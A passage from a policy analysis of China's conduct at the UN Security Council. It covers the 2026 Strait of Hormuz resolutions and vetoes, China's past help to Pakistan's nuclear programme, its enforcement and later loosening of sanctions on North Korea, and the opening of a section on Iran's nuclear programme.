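The Gulf states' first Security Council resolution, proposed by Bahrain, condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and demanded that they stop. The Council adopted it as Resolution 2817 on 11 March with 13 votes, while China and Russia abstained. It also condemned Iranian actions aimed at closing the strait, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes* (2026).

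China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said he supported the concerns of the Gulf countries but that the resolution did not reflect the "root cause" of the conflict in a balanced way (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). Russia's rival draft, which urged all parties to stop fighting without naming any, received only four votes.

Bahrain circulated a second, more ambitious draft on 21 March. It would have invoked Chapter VII and authorised any state to use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force, to keep the strait open. The authority would have had no end date and covered waters "in and around" the strait. China and Russia objected that the draft set no clear limits on force and ignored the causes of the war, and they urged Bahrain to drop it. PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution* reports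 that France also opposed authorising force.

Bahrain then rewrote the text again and again. The table gives the main changes that Security Council Report describes.

| Version | What it said about force |
|---|---|
| First draft, 21 March | Authorised "all necessary means" under Chapter VII, with no end date |
| Third revision | Kept the authority to use force, but no longer mentioned Chapter VII |
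| Fourth revision | Limited the authority to the strait and adjacent waters, for at least six months |
| French compromise | Authorised "all defensive means necessary" |
| Final text, 6 April | Authorised nothing and "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts |

The final version still demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and obstructing traffic, and still found that Iran's actions threatened international peace and security. It said the Council was ready to consider further measures against anyone who undermined navigation. It also stated that it applied only to Hormuz and created no customary law. The 2008 resolution on Somali piracy, which China supported, had similar limits.

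On 7 April eleven members voted for the draft, China and Russia vetoed it, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. France, which had objected to earlier versions, voted in favour. The UAE said it "deeply regrets" the outcome, while Iran's delegation thanked China and Russia for their "responsible conduct", according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia and China Veto UN Security Council Resolution on Hormuz Security* (2026).

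Fu said the war "should never have happened" and called on the United States and Israel to stop their "illegal military actions". He argued that passing the draft while Washington was threatening "the very survival of a civilization" would send an extremely wrong message, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). He also cited Libya, where China's abstention in 2011 had let through a mandate that NATO used to help overthrow Gaddafi. Fung and Ghiselli (2026), in *Iran Crisis Puts China's UN Diplomacy to the Test*, quote his concern about giving a "veneer for unauthorised military operations".

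China's fear that the Hormuz resolution could be used to justify force, as the Libya resolution was, was reasonable, although Bahrain had removed most of the wording that would have made this easy. The Libya resolution authorised "all necessary measures", while the final Hormuz draft authorised nothing. Escorting a merchant ship and defending it from attack is already lawful, so the draft gave navies no new rights. But it encouraged states "to deter attempts to close" the strait, and Washington could have described bombing a missile battery on the Iranian coast as deterrence. The United States has stretched old resolutions before, as in 2003, when it and Britain justified the invasion of Iraq partly by resolutions that the Council had adopted after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

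The objection to the finding that Iran threatened peace is weaker. Four weeks earlier, China had let Resolution 2817 pass, and that resolution already called Iran's attacks a serious threat to international peace and security.

### What lay behind the veto

Courtney Fung, who has studied Chinese peacekeeping, and Andrea Ghiselli of the University of Exeter see the veto as more a pragmatic calculation than a defence of principle. They point out that it hurt China too, since each veto weakens the only global security body in which China has equal standing with the United States. Beijing tried to limit the damage by also criticising Iran and by pointing to a five-point peace plan it had issued with Pakistan.

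They argue that China could wait at first because its economy runs increasingly on electricity, it has vast coal reserves and oil stocks, and its ships were still passing through the strait. But a long war could cause a global recession, which would hurt China badly because it relies on exports to make up for weak demand at home. China also had hundreds of thousands of citizens in the region and no settled plan for protecting them. Trump's visit to Beijing had already slipped from April to May, and hosting him during active fighting might have looked like approval of the war.

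So China had reason to help end the war, and there is some evidence that it did. Fung and Ghiselli say they have heard "credible accounts" that China played an important part in coordinating with Tehran and Washington before the ceasefire that Pakistan brokered in April. The accounts are anonymous, but China had the contacts and the motive. If they are accurate, China provided a benefit to every oil importer, and it did so by persuading a government rather than forcing it, as it had persuaded Sudan over Darfur.

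China's veto may have mattered less than it seemed, because Russia's veto alone would have defeated the draft. China could have abstained and avoided offending the Gulf states without changing the outcome. Its no vote suggests that Beijing wanted to state its objection openly or had promised not to leave Moscow isolated. The China MENA Newsletter's *China's Veto in the UNSC* argues that Gulf Arabs value China as a business partner and do not expect much from it on security, so the vote probably confirmed what they already thought.

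### From May to December

The United States and Bahrain tried again in May with a draft that demanded an end to Iran's attacks, mining and tolls in the strait. One diplomat said China called the text biased and objected to its use of Chapter VII, according to The Straits Times' *US-proposed Iran resolution at UN faces likely vetoes from China, Russia*. China held the Council's rotating presidency that month, and Fu said he would not put the draft to a vote if the choice were his. China and Russia circulated an alternative that called on the parties to stop fighting and negotiate and stressed the importance of free navigation, according to Mail.ru's *Россия и КНР заблокировали резолюцию Совбеза ООН по Ирану*. The American draft does not appear to have reached a vote, since Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counted Bahrain's earlier draft as the only one vetoed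 so far that year.

Beijing and Washington were closer on substance than these disputes suggest. Reuters' *China's U.N. ambassador criticizes US Hormuz resolution* reports that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the White House said both agreed the strait must stay open and that Xi opposed its militarisation and any toll. This is the American account, but it fits China's interests, since a toll would fall heavily on China, the biggest buyer of Gulf oil. Xi's opposition to "militarisation" could apply to American escorts as well as Iranian mines.

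An interim peace deal in June collapsed. Tan (2026) reported in *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade* that Trump again blockaded all Iranian ports in July. On 20 July the Houthis declared a maritime embargo against Saudi Arabia. The embargo threatened Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Analysts in China had already called for stronger naval escorts, according to Chen (2026) in *China urged to boost navy escorts and find other routes*.

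Beijing chose to keep its tankers out of danger. In late July, two state-controlled companies, COSCO and China Merchants, stopped sending oil tankers through both straits. Before the war, they carried about half of China's crude imports from the Middle East. Industry executives told Reuters that the decision followed communications with central authorities (*China's state shippers deploy oil tankers outside Gulf, avoid chokepoints*, carried by The Citizen). The companies' ships instead loaded off Oman and at Fujairah, a UAE port outside the Strait of Hormuz, often from other tankers.

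This was profitable. A supertanker on the Oman–China route earned a margin of around $110,000 a day, up from $30,000–40,000 before the war. Ship-to-ship transfers in the Gulf of Oman involving Chinese and Hong Kong-owned vessels rose from under 30,000 barrels a day in January and February to more than 600,000 in June and July.

Some of the oil on sale outside the strait had arrived by pipeline, but others had to bring the rest through. US Central Command said its forces had protected more than 4,000 commercial vessels crossing the strait in recent months, including tankers carrying 2 billion barrels of crude, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Washington has good reason to count generously, but part of China's oil must still have passed through waters that American ships were guarding, at no charge to Beijing.

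*Can China restrain Iran?* (Nakhoul and Azhari, 2026) reports, citing regional sources, that Gulf governments asked China, Iran's largest trading partner, to apply quiet economic pressure on Iran to open both straits, because the war had shown the limits of American power. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, held dozens of calls and meetings, and an envoy toured the Gulf capitals and Iran. Whatever Beijing said in private, the strait stayed shut. At the end of July, Saudi Arabia announced its own naval force with 14 participating countries.

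The old exemption was also failing. In August three China-linked supertankers turned back in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Bloomberg's *Three Chinese Tankers U-Turn in Hormuz as Risks Remain High* (2026). The navy's 49th task force left Hainan that month, again for the Gulf of Aden and Somalia.

China continued to distinguish between Iran and the Houthis in the UN Security Council. In September it and Russia vetoed a draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). On 12 November it voted to renew the sanctions on Yemen for a year (24 Chasa, *Съветът за сигурност на ООН удължи санкциите срещу Йемен*). Yemen's recognised government is fighting the Houthis and wants those sanctions, so China was supporting a host government against rebels, whereas a vote to punish Iran would have meant coercing a government.

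More than 30 attacks struck ships in the strait in October, the highest monthly number of the conflict, according to CGTN's *Hormuz tensions rise as US-Iran standoff deepens* (2026). A UN official told the Council that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had confirmed 134 incidents and the deaths of 25 seafarers by 11 November, Mehr News' *تشدید تنش‌ها در تنگه هرمز و باب المندب* reports. Iran then blacklisted 26 service ships, mostly tugs that rescue damaged vessels and help move oil between tankers, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Now Attacking the Fleet of Tugboats Keeping Hormuz Open*.

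Trackers could see 5.4 ships a day crossing the Strait of Hormuz at the end of November, down from 84.8 before the war. The true number is higher, because many ships switch off their signals to avoid attack. In early December, talks between the United States and Iran remained deadlocked, according to AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, and Iran said its conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable.

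### Free rider or objector?

The case that China is free riding rests on its stake in the strait. Collins writes that no country has more to lose by volume. China has a large navy, with warships a few days' sailing away, but it has sent none to protect other countries' ships in the strait. It also voted against a text that only encouraged others to protect ships there, and then bought oil that others had brought out under fire.

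Chinese officials reply that Washington and Israel in effect closed the strait by attacking Iran without a Security Council mandate, and should reopen it by ending the attack. The Diplomat made the same argument in 2014 about who should fix Iraq. The argument is stronger here because the attack led directly to the closure, within days rather than years. The US Navy is also blockading Iranian ports while it guards other sea lanes. A government that considers the war illegal can consistently refuse to lend it legitimacy, and American allies that had no quarrel with Washington also stayed away.

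The veto fits this second account better than the first. If China had acted selfishly, it would have abstained, let the Gulf states have their resolution and hoped that the escorts succeeded. Instead it made the task slightly harder for the countries most likely to reopen the route for its own oil, because it cared more about denying cover to an American war. It may also have guessed that the escorts would go ahead regardless, as they did.

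But objecting to legal cover for others does not explain why China kept its own warships away. A navy doesn't need a resolution to escort a willing merchant ship through an international strait, and China could have done so under its own command rather than an American one, as it does off Somalia. Comparing the three cases suggests other reasons.

| | Somalia | Red Sea | Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
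| Attackers | Pirates | Armed movement backed by Iran | A friendly government |
| Could Chinese ships get an exemption? | No | Yes, unreliably | Yes, until about the summer |
| Risk to a Chinese escort | Low | Drones and missiles | Mines, drones and missiles |
| Other powers already fighting | No | Yes | Yes |
| China's naval role | Regular convoys, open to foreigners | A few reported escorts of Chinese ships | None reported |

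Pirates seized any ship worth a ransom and had no political aims that Beijing could appeal to, so China could protect its sailors only by guarding them. The Houthis and Iran chose their targets by nationality, at least in principle, so China could ask them to leave its ships alone. An exemption costs less than a naval campaign and keeps the attacker's goodwill. But China still did not send escorts after Iran's exemption broke down, which suggests that the danger of escorting ships mattered more than the availability of exemptions. A Chinese destroyer in the strait might have had to shoot at Iranian forces or confront an American blockade that was stopping ships bound for China.

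This makes R high in the payment rule for two separate reasons, and many navies would stay home given the same figures. China is not free riding in the strict sense if it would stay away even without American ships there, but nobody can test that while the ships are present. The state companies took their tankers out of the strait and went on loading oil on the other side of it.

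## What has China done to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to North Korea?

China has both helped and hindered the spread of nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s it apparently gave Pakistan the material and the design for a bomb. In 2017 it cut off most of the export earnings of its ally North Korea for testing bombs and missiles. This is the closest China has come to supporting the use of coercion to restrain another state, and it has since let much of that pressure lapse.

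### Helping Pakistan

Communist China at first rejected the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons, as Medeiros (2002) recounts in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on two decades of American-Chinese negotiations. China refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons and the recognised nuclear powers promise not to help them do so. It became more cautious in practice after its own first test in 1964. Its foreign minister said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs, and Beijing reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya.

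Pakistan was the exception, probably because both countries had fought wars with India. In 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, China verbally agreed to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, according to CIA estimates described in Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan*. In 1976 it made a "hedged and conditional commitment" to provide weapons technology. Declassified files published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington, show that in 1982 Chinese diplomats refused to give an "unequivocal answer" about such help. The State Department concluded in 1983 that the two countries had cooperated on bomb material and possibly on weapon design.

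The most detailed account of China's help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons program comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment. In a purported 2004 letter, he wrote that China had supplied drawings of a weapon, 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and tonnes of uranium gas. A blog post, *Chinese aid to Pakistan’s nuclear weapons program* (2017), dates the delivery to 1981 and says the material was enough for two bombs. By Khan's account, Pakistan offered to return the uranium once it could make its own, but China told it to keep the material in thanks for Pakistani help with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

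Khan is a poor witness. Pakistan had just placed him under house arrest for selling nuclear technology abroad, so he had good reason to spread the blame, and Beijing denied helping. But Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) compares his account of Chinese help with American files, and the account fits them. In 2004 Libya also handed over bomb drawings it had bought from Khan's network, some with notes in Chinese. Khan also sold to North Korea, so a programme that China had helped went on to supply a neighbour that China did not want to have the bomb.

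### What American pressure changed

China wanted to buy American nuclear reactors in the early 1980s. American law forbade companies to sell them to China until the two governments had a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks began in 1981, but Washington suspended them because China was selling uranium to Argentina, Brazil and South Africa without safeguards. Safeguards are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. By the mid-1980s China had joined the agency, promised to export only under safeguards and publicly endorsed non-proliferation. The two governments signed the agreement in 1985.

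Washington switched to threatening sanctions in the early 1990s over Chinese dealings with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. Medeiros judges that this had limited effect. China did join the NPT in March 1992, but it had other reasons. France had said it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Beijing was also repairing its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and it announced its decision during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first leader of a big rich democracy to visit since then.

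China kept helping Pakistan after it joined the treaty. By 1995 a Chinese state company had sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which are centrifuge parts. Washington held up loans for American exports to China, and in May 1996 Beijing promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The Clinton administration then offered to put the unused 1985 agreement into effect. China responded with its largest set of commitments up to that point. It published rules on nuclear exports, joined an exporters' forum called the Zangger Committee and agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran.

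Medeiros concludes that American policy played a "significant and enduring role" in these changes. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, he repeated this conclusion in his later book, *Reluctant Restraint*. He doesn't claim that Washington did it alone, since China also had to accept that proliferation was dangerous, build offices able to control its exporters, and decide which foreign relationships mattered most. American influence was much weaker on missile sales than on nuclear ones.

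China was joining international bodies of every kind in those years and might have joined these anyway. That probably explains the general direction, but not why so many specific promises came around the time of a deal or a threat from Washington. Medeiros also found that Chinese officials came to treat some of their pledges as political commitments, which depended on relations with the United States. American missile defence plans, for example, made China less willing to support arms control. A state whose restraint depends on good relations may abandon it when they worsen.

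China still makes an exception for Pakistan. In 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell reactors to any state the NPT defines as non-nuclear unless that state opens all its nuclear sites to inspection. Pakistan, which is not in the NPT, keeps its military sites closed to inspectors. By the time it joined the group, China had built one reactor at Chashma and agreed to a second. It later supplied a third and a fourth there, arguing that an earlier deal covered them, and then two larger ones at Karachi. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began at the end of 2024.

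The IAEA inspects these reactors, so they are an unlikely source of bomb material and supplying them does not breach the NPT. China can also point out that Washington persuaded the group in 2008 to exempt India, which is in the same legal position. Few other members accept that an agreement made before 2004 can cover reactors ordered so long afterwards. But the group cannot punish a member, and China has faced almost no consequences for ignoring the complaint.

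### Closing the loopholes on North Korea

Restraining Chinese companies' exports was easier for China than stopping North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, because that meant putting pressure on an allied government. China began by hosting six-party talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. North Korea promised at the talks in 2005 to give up nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down within a few years. China voted for sanctions after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, the first of which was in October 2006.

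For a decade those votes did little harm to North Korea's economy, since the sanctions mostly covered weapons and luxury goods. China's recorded trade with North Korea rose from about $1.7 billion in 2006 to more than $6 billion in 2013. In March 2016 the UN Security Council banned North Korean coal exports but exempted sales for people's "livelihood", and China bought a record 22.5 million tonnes that year. In November the Council replaced the exemption with a cap of 7.5 million tonnes or $400 million a year, whichever came first.

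Beijing announced in February 2017 that it would buy no more North Korean coal that year. The UN Security Council then adopted four new sets of measures in six months, all unanimously. A fifth resolution that year, adopted in March, only renewed the panel of experts, the independent group that reported sanctions breaches to the Council.

| Resolution | What had happened | Coal | Oil | North Korean workers abroad |
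|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2356, June | Missile tests | Cap stayed | No change | No change |
| 2371, August | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban | No change | No increase in numbers |
| 2375, September | Sixth nuclear test | Ban stayed | Refined products: 2 million barrels a year. Crude: frozen at the past year's level | No new permits |
| 2397, December | Another long-range missile test | Ban stayed | Refined products: 500,000 barrels a year. Crude: 4 million barrels a year | Home within 24 months |

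The June resolution only added people and organisations to a blacklist. The August one did the most damage because it ended all the permitted coal and iron sales described in UN News' *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*. It also banned seafood and lead exports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)*. In September the Council added textiles, which Japan's ambassador valued at $800 million a year. His American colleague said the bans now covered 90% of North Korea's exports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017). States also had to close joint ventures with North Korean firms within 120 days.

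The oil limits were much stricter on refined fuel than on crude. North Korea had imported 4.5 million barrels of refined products in 2016, and the final cap cut that by 89%, according to an American fact sheet that London Korean Links reposted as *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). The crude cap, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* (2017) also gives as 525,000 tonnes, matched what outsiders thought China was already sending through its pipeline. The American Society of International Law likewise describes it as a cap at then-current levels. The United States had asked for a complete oil embargo in September but did not get it.

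### What Chinese customs recorded

Chinese customs figures show how much of this Beijing carried out.

| China's recorded trade | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from North Korea | about $2.6bn | $1.7bn | $0.2bn |
| Sold to North Korea | about $3.1bn | $3.3bn | $2.2bn |
| Total | about $5.7bn | $5.1bn | $2.4bn |

China's imports from North Korea fell by a third in 2017 and by 88% in 2018. Its exports to the North rose slightly in 2017, because the UN Security Council had not restricted ordinary goods for most of that year, and fell by a third in 2018. In November 2017 Chinese customs recorded no imports of North Korean coal, iron ore or lead, and no exports of petrol, diesel or jet fuel to the North. Chinese authorities also ordered North Korean restaurants and other joint businesses to close.

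These are China's own figures about its compliance. They omit smuggling, and China stopped publishing its crude oil deliveries to North Korea in 2014. But outside evidence is consistent with the figures. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, its worst two years since the famine of the 1990s.

The sanctions cost China little economically. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in August 2017 that China would bear most of the cost. He was right about trade, since no other country had much trade with North Korea to lose, but the $2.7 billion lost between 2017 and 2018 was less than 0.1% of China's foreign trade. Traders in the border city of Dandong lost their living, but the effect on the national economy was probably negligible. The political damage was more serious, because China was hurting its only treaty ally. Ties chilled after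 the votes, according to AP's *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un arrives in Beijing* (2026), and Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un did not meet until March 2018.

### Why China squeezed in 2017

China had tolerated North Korea's programme for years, and analysts disagree about why it began to support tougher sanctions. A common explanation is that Beijing feared an American attack, and sanctions were clearly better for China than a war next door. This fear probably helped the later resolutions pass quickly. President Trump threatened "fire and fury" on 8 August 2017, and at the September vote his ambassador said of the weapons programme that "we will act to stop it ourselves". But fear of war can't explain how the pressure began, because China accepted the coal cap under President Obama and voted for the full coal ban three days before Trump's threat. Recorded trade also stayed low after Trump met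 Kim in June 2018 and the danger of a strike receded.

American penalties on Chinese banks explain more about how strictly China enforced the sanctions. In June 2017 the US Treasury moved to cut the small Bank of Dandong off from the American financial system. In September the treasury secretary threatened to cut off China as a whole if it ignored the new sanctions, and Trump signed an order allowing penalties on any bank that handled North Korean trade. That same month, China's central bank told lenders to take no new North Korean business. A large bank that lost access to dollars could lose most of its foreign business, which would outweigh any profit from trade through Dandong. But Washington never penalized a large Chinese bank, which weakens this explanation. The penalties also don't explain China's votes in the Security Council, since China could have told its banks to be careful and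 still resisted a ban on coal.

Anger with Kim must have made all this easier. Assassins killed his half-brother, who had lived under Chinese protection in Macau, five days before China suspended coal purchases. In May, Kim launched a missile on the day Xi opened a summit on his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In September, Kim tested his largest bomb while Xi was hosting the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. The explosion shook Chinese towns across the border. But China had also been angry in 2006 and 2013, and had punished the North much less.

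The wish to keep out American missile defences is a weak explanation for China's cooperation. China did call for the removal of the THAAD system, over which it had punished South Korea, in the speech explaining its September vote. A quieter North Korea would also have weakened the case for such systems. But THAAD had already arrived, and helping Washington did not get it removed. Medeiros's earlier evidence suggests that missile defence makes China less cooperative.

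The remaining explanation is that China was trying to improve relations with the United States. After his election Trump had questioned whether he needed to keep to the "One China" policy, under which Washington does not recognise Taiwan as a state. He reaffirmed the policy in a call with Xi on 9 February 2017, and China suspended purchases of North Korean coal nine days later. In April he said openly that China would get a better trade deal if it solved the North Korean problem. *A Plum for a Peach?* argues that China's help depends on reassurance about Taiwan, which fits this sequence, as does what Medeiros found about the 1990s. China may also have suspended the purchases because it was close to using up its annual cap by value and had exceeded a temporary limit in December, but that did not require a public announcement.

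Probably no single motive was enough. Hope of a bargain and anger with Kim best explain China's first steps, while the threats against banks and the fear of war explain how far it went in the autumn. In the payment rule, the side gain (S) was unusually large in 2017, and so was what China stood to lose by doing nothing.

### Letting the pressure drop

Once China had helped to impose the sanctions, it could not lift them alone, because that required a Security Council vote, which the United States could veto. It could only enforce them less. In 2018 the panel of experts reported a massive increase in fuel transfers from tankers to North Korean ships at sea. It later reported, citing one government's estimate, that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019. Chinese barges picked up most of it off the North Korean coast and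 carried it to Chinese ports.

Beijing replied that it was meeting its obligations and wanted firmer proof. When Washington told the sanctions committee that the North had exceeded its fuel cap, China and Russia stopped the committee from making that finding. The smuggled coal was only a fraction of the 2016 trade, so the sanctions still hurt the North. But a determined coastguard could easily have found barges unloading at large Chinese ports.

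Many North Korean labourers stayed in China after 22 December 2019, the Security Council's deadline for sending all of them home. Western governments had first proposed a deadline of 12 months, which the drafters doubled at the last minute, as Reuters' *South Korea weighs support for tougher sanctions on North* (2017) reported. Six days before the deadline, China and Russia proposed a draft resolution to scrap the requirement, along with the bans on textiles and seafood, but they never put it to a vote.

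In March 2022 North Korea tested an intercontinental missile for the first time since 2017. The Security Council had promised in a December 2017 resolution, which China voted for, to restrict oil further if North Korea tested another one. The United States proposed cutting both oil caps by a quarter. On 26 May thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first veto of sanctions on North Korea since they began in 2006. China argued that more sanctions would not help and that Washington had given Kim nothing in return for his pause in testing. The second point has some truth, since the talks with Trump had collapsed in 2019 without any sanctions relief. But China had accepted the condition in 2017 without asking for American concessions first.

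The panel of experts stopped its monitoring two years later, after Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024. China abstained from the vote. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority and China is not a member.

### Silence in 2025 and 2026

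China used to call routinely for the "denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula", and Xi endorsed efforts towards it in Pyongyang in 2019. In November 2025 Beijing left North Korean disarmament out of its arms control white paper for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Mint's *Why China stopped publicly urging for North Korean denuclearization*. In May 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi shared the goal of denuclearising the North. China's foreign ministry would not confirm this and said only that it was working for a political settlement "in its own way", according to Anadolu's *China seeks 'political settlement' of North Korea's nuclear issue* (2026).

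Xi said nothing in public about North Korea's nuclear weapons when he visited Pyongyang in June, days after Kim had unveiled a new plant for bomb fuel. The Carnegie Endowment's Tong Zhao calls this a "very significant policy change to tacitly accept the reality of a nuclear North Korea" in WKYU's *China re‑centers North Korea ties as nuclear silence reshapes balance* (2026). Kim then made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years. On 1 December Xi promised to stand "firmly behind" the North's socialist cause under Kim's leadership, and the official accounts again left out denuclearisation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China*.

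South Korea's government reads the silence more hopefully. According to The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), an official in the president's office pointed out that China has never described the North as a nuclear weapons state, and cited a joint declaration by China, Russia and the United States in November. The declaration gives this reading little support, because its text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three to "a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and does not mention North Korea. China's ambassador in Seoul was firmer and said that China's support for the NPT remained unchanged, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea* (2026). But he was speaking to South Koreans,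 and what China tells Pyongyang matters more.

The two readings are compatible, because China can tolerate the weapons without granting them a legal status that others would then claim. Zheng Jiyong of Tianjin Foreign Studies University describes the policy in roughly this way. He calls it "stabilisation first, denuclearisation later" and says it does not amount to recognition, according to ABC Color's *Xi elude la desnuclearización en su viaje a Pionyang* (2026).

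Beijing's enforcement is just as ambiguous. According to KBS World, Park Jong-chol of Gyeongsang National University told a seminar in Seoul in December 2025 that China, unlike Russia, was keeping the UN sanctions in place, and that this had held back exchanges with the North that year. He also said that China let North Korean workers stay in border areas on humanitarian grounds, and that cars, heavy equipment and building materials were steadily crossing the border. The December 2017 resolution bans vehicles and machinery.

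Recorded trade between China and North Korea reached about $2.7 billion in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, according to Mediafax's *Kim Jong-un a ajuns în China cu trenul blindat* (2026). That is around half the 2017 figure, so the bans continue to limit what China buys openly. China accounts for about 98% of the North's official trade and could badly damage the North's economy if it chose to.

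### What Beijing feared more than the bomb

At the September 2017 vote, China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, came close to listing his government's real fears. He hoped the United States would not try to change or collapse the North Korean regime, hurry Korean reunification, or send troops north of the 38th parallel, which runs near the border between the two Koreas. The American secretary of state had publicly given these four assurances that summer, and Russia complained that the sponsors had been reluctant to reaffirm them. China had fought the United States from 1950 to 1953 over American troops north of the parallel. A collapse would also leave nobody sure who controlled the bombs, in addition to creating the refugees that already worried Beijing in 2009.

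The sanctions reflected these fears. China agreed to stop buying from North Korea, cutting the regime's income, but kept supplying crude oil, without which North Korea's army and farms might have stopped working. According to Steptoe's legal note *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321 2371 2375*, the September measures stopped short of steps likely to cause a crisis in the near term. The Council also exempted the hydroelectric dams that China and North Korea run together on their border river.

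North Korea's weapons, by contrast, threaten China mostly through the way other countries react to them. Kim aims his missiles at the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders have worried since the early 1970s that Japan might build a bomb, and China opposed the North's programme partly because it could lead Japan and South Korea to do so. That danger has grown slowly, and neither country has built one, whereas the North could collapse in a week. It therefore made sense for Beijing to press for restraint only until the risk of causing a collapse outweighed the risk from the weapons.

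Sceptics can fairly say that China exaggerated the risk of collapse. North Korea closed its own border in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and by 2021 its recorded trade with China had fallen to about $0.3 billion, some 94% below the 2017 level. The regime survived, as it had survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. China could therefore probably have pressed much harder in 2017 without bringing Kim down. The closure was not a full test, because crude oil seems to have kept flowing and North Korea had chosen the closure itself. More pressure from China might not have disarmed Kim either, since he kept his weapons through worse hardship than the sanctions had caused.

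This lowers the difference that China's effort makes, which is Δq in the payment rule. Russia has lowered it further by sending North Korea oil, food and arms in exchange for soldiers and shells. If China pressed North Korea now, it would lose influence in Pyongyang, some of it to Moscow, and would have less chance of changing what Kim does.

China now has less to gain in its relations with Washington from pressing North Korea, too. Patricia Kim of Brookings told Mint that without American pressure Beijing had "little reason to recalibrate its hands-off approach", since the Trump administration no longer makes the North's disarmament a central condition of relations with China. The weapons are also of some use to China in its rivalry with Washington, because a nuclear-armed North Korea pins down American forces that might otherwise go to Taiwan. In The Korea Herald's *Summit shows China more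 focused on countering US influence*, Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute says that China is "more focused on denying US influence than denying North Korea nuclear weapons".

China has not yet felt the full harm of this policy. Zhao points out that accepting a nuclear North could drive South Korea and Japan closer to Washington. Zheng thinks that pressing Pyongyang harder would do the same, because a more dangerous peninsula would give the three allies more reason to coordinate their forces. If both are right, China faces a stronger American alliance either way, and for now it has chosen to accept a nuclear North, which keeps Kim friendly.

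## How has China treated the effort to restrain Iran's nuclear programme?

China helped Iran's nuclear programme before voting to restrain it. It supplied small research reactors for a nuclear centre at Isfahan. In 1991 it also supplied 1.8 tonnes of uranium, which Iran hid from inspectors for more than a decade. In 1997 China promised to end this cooperation as part of its bargain with the Clinton administration.

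In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that splits easily. Most power reactors need less than 5% and a bomb about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Iran said it wanted only electricity. In February 2006 the board of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with China in favour.

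### Sanctions that left the oil alone

China voted for all four rounds of UN sanctions that followed. Each was weaker than what Western governments had first proposed.

| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | What it imposed | What the negotiators dropped or softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile supplies, some asset freezes | A travel ban became a duty to report travel |
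| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | Limits on loans and on arms sales to Iran became voluntary |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel ban on a few officials | Penalties on two big banks became a call for vigilance |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, a panel of experts | Curbs on energy investment and on the central bank |

The UN resolutions were negotiated in private, so it is hard to say who removed what from the drafts. Diplomats' accounts suggest that Russia did most to trim the early texts, partly to protect the reactor it was building at Bushehr, while China cared most about energy and trade. The 2010 resolution mentions Iran's energy revenue only in its preamble, as a possible source of money for the nuclear programme. No UN resolution banned buying Iranian oil, which later gave China its best legal defence for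 doing so.

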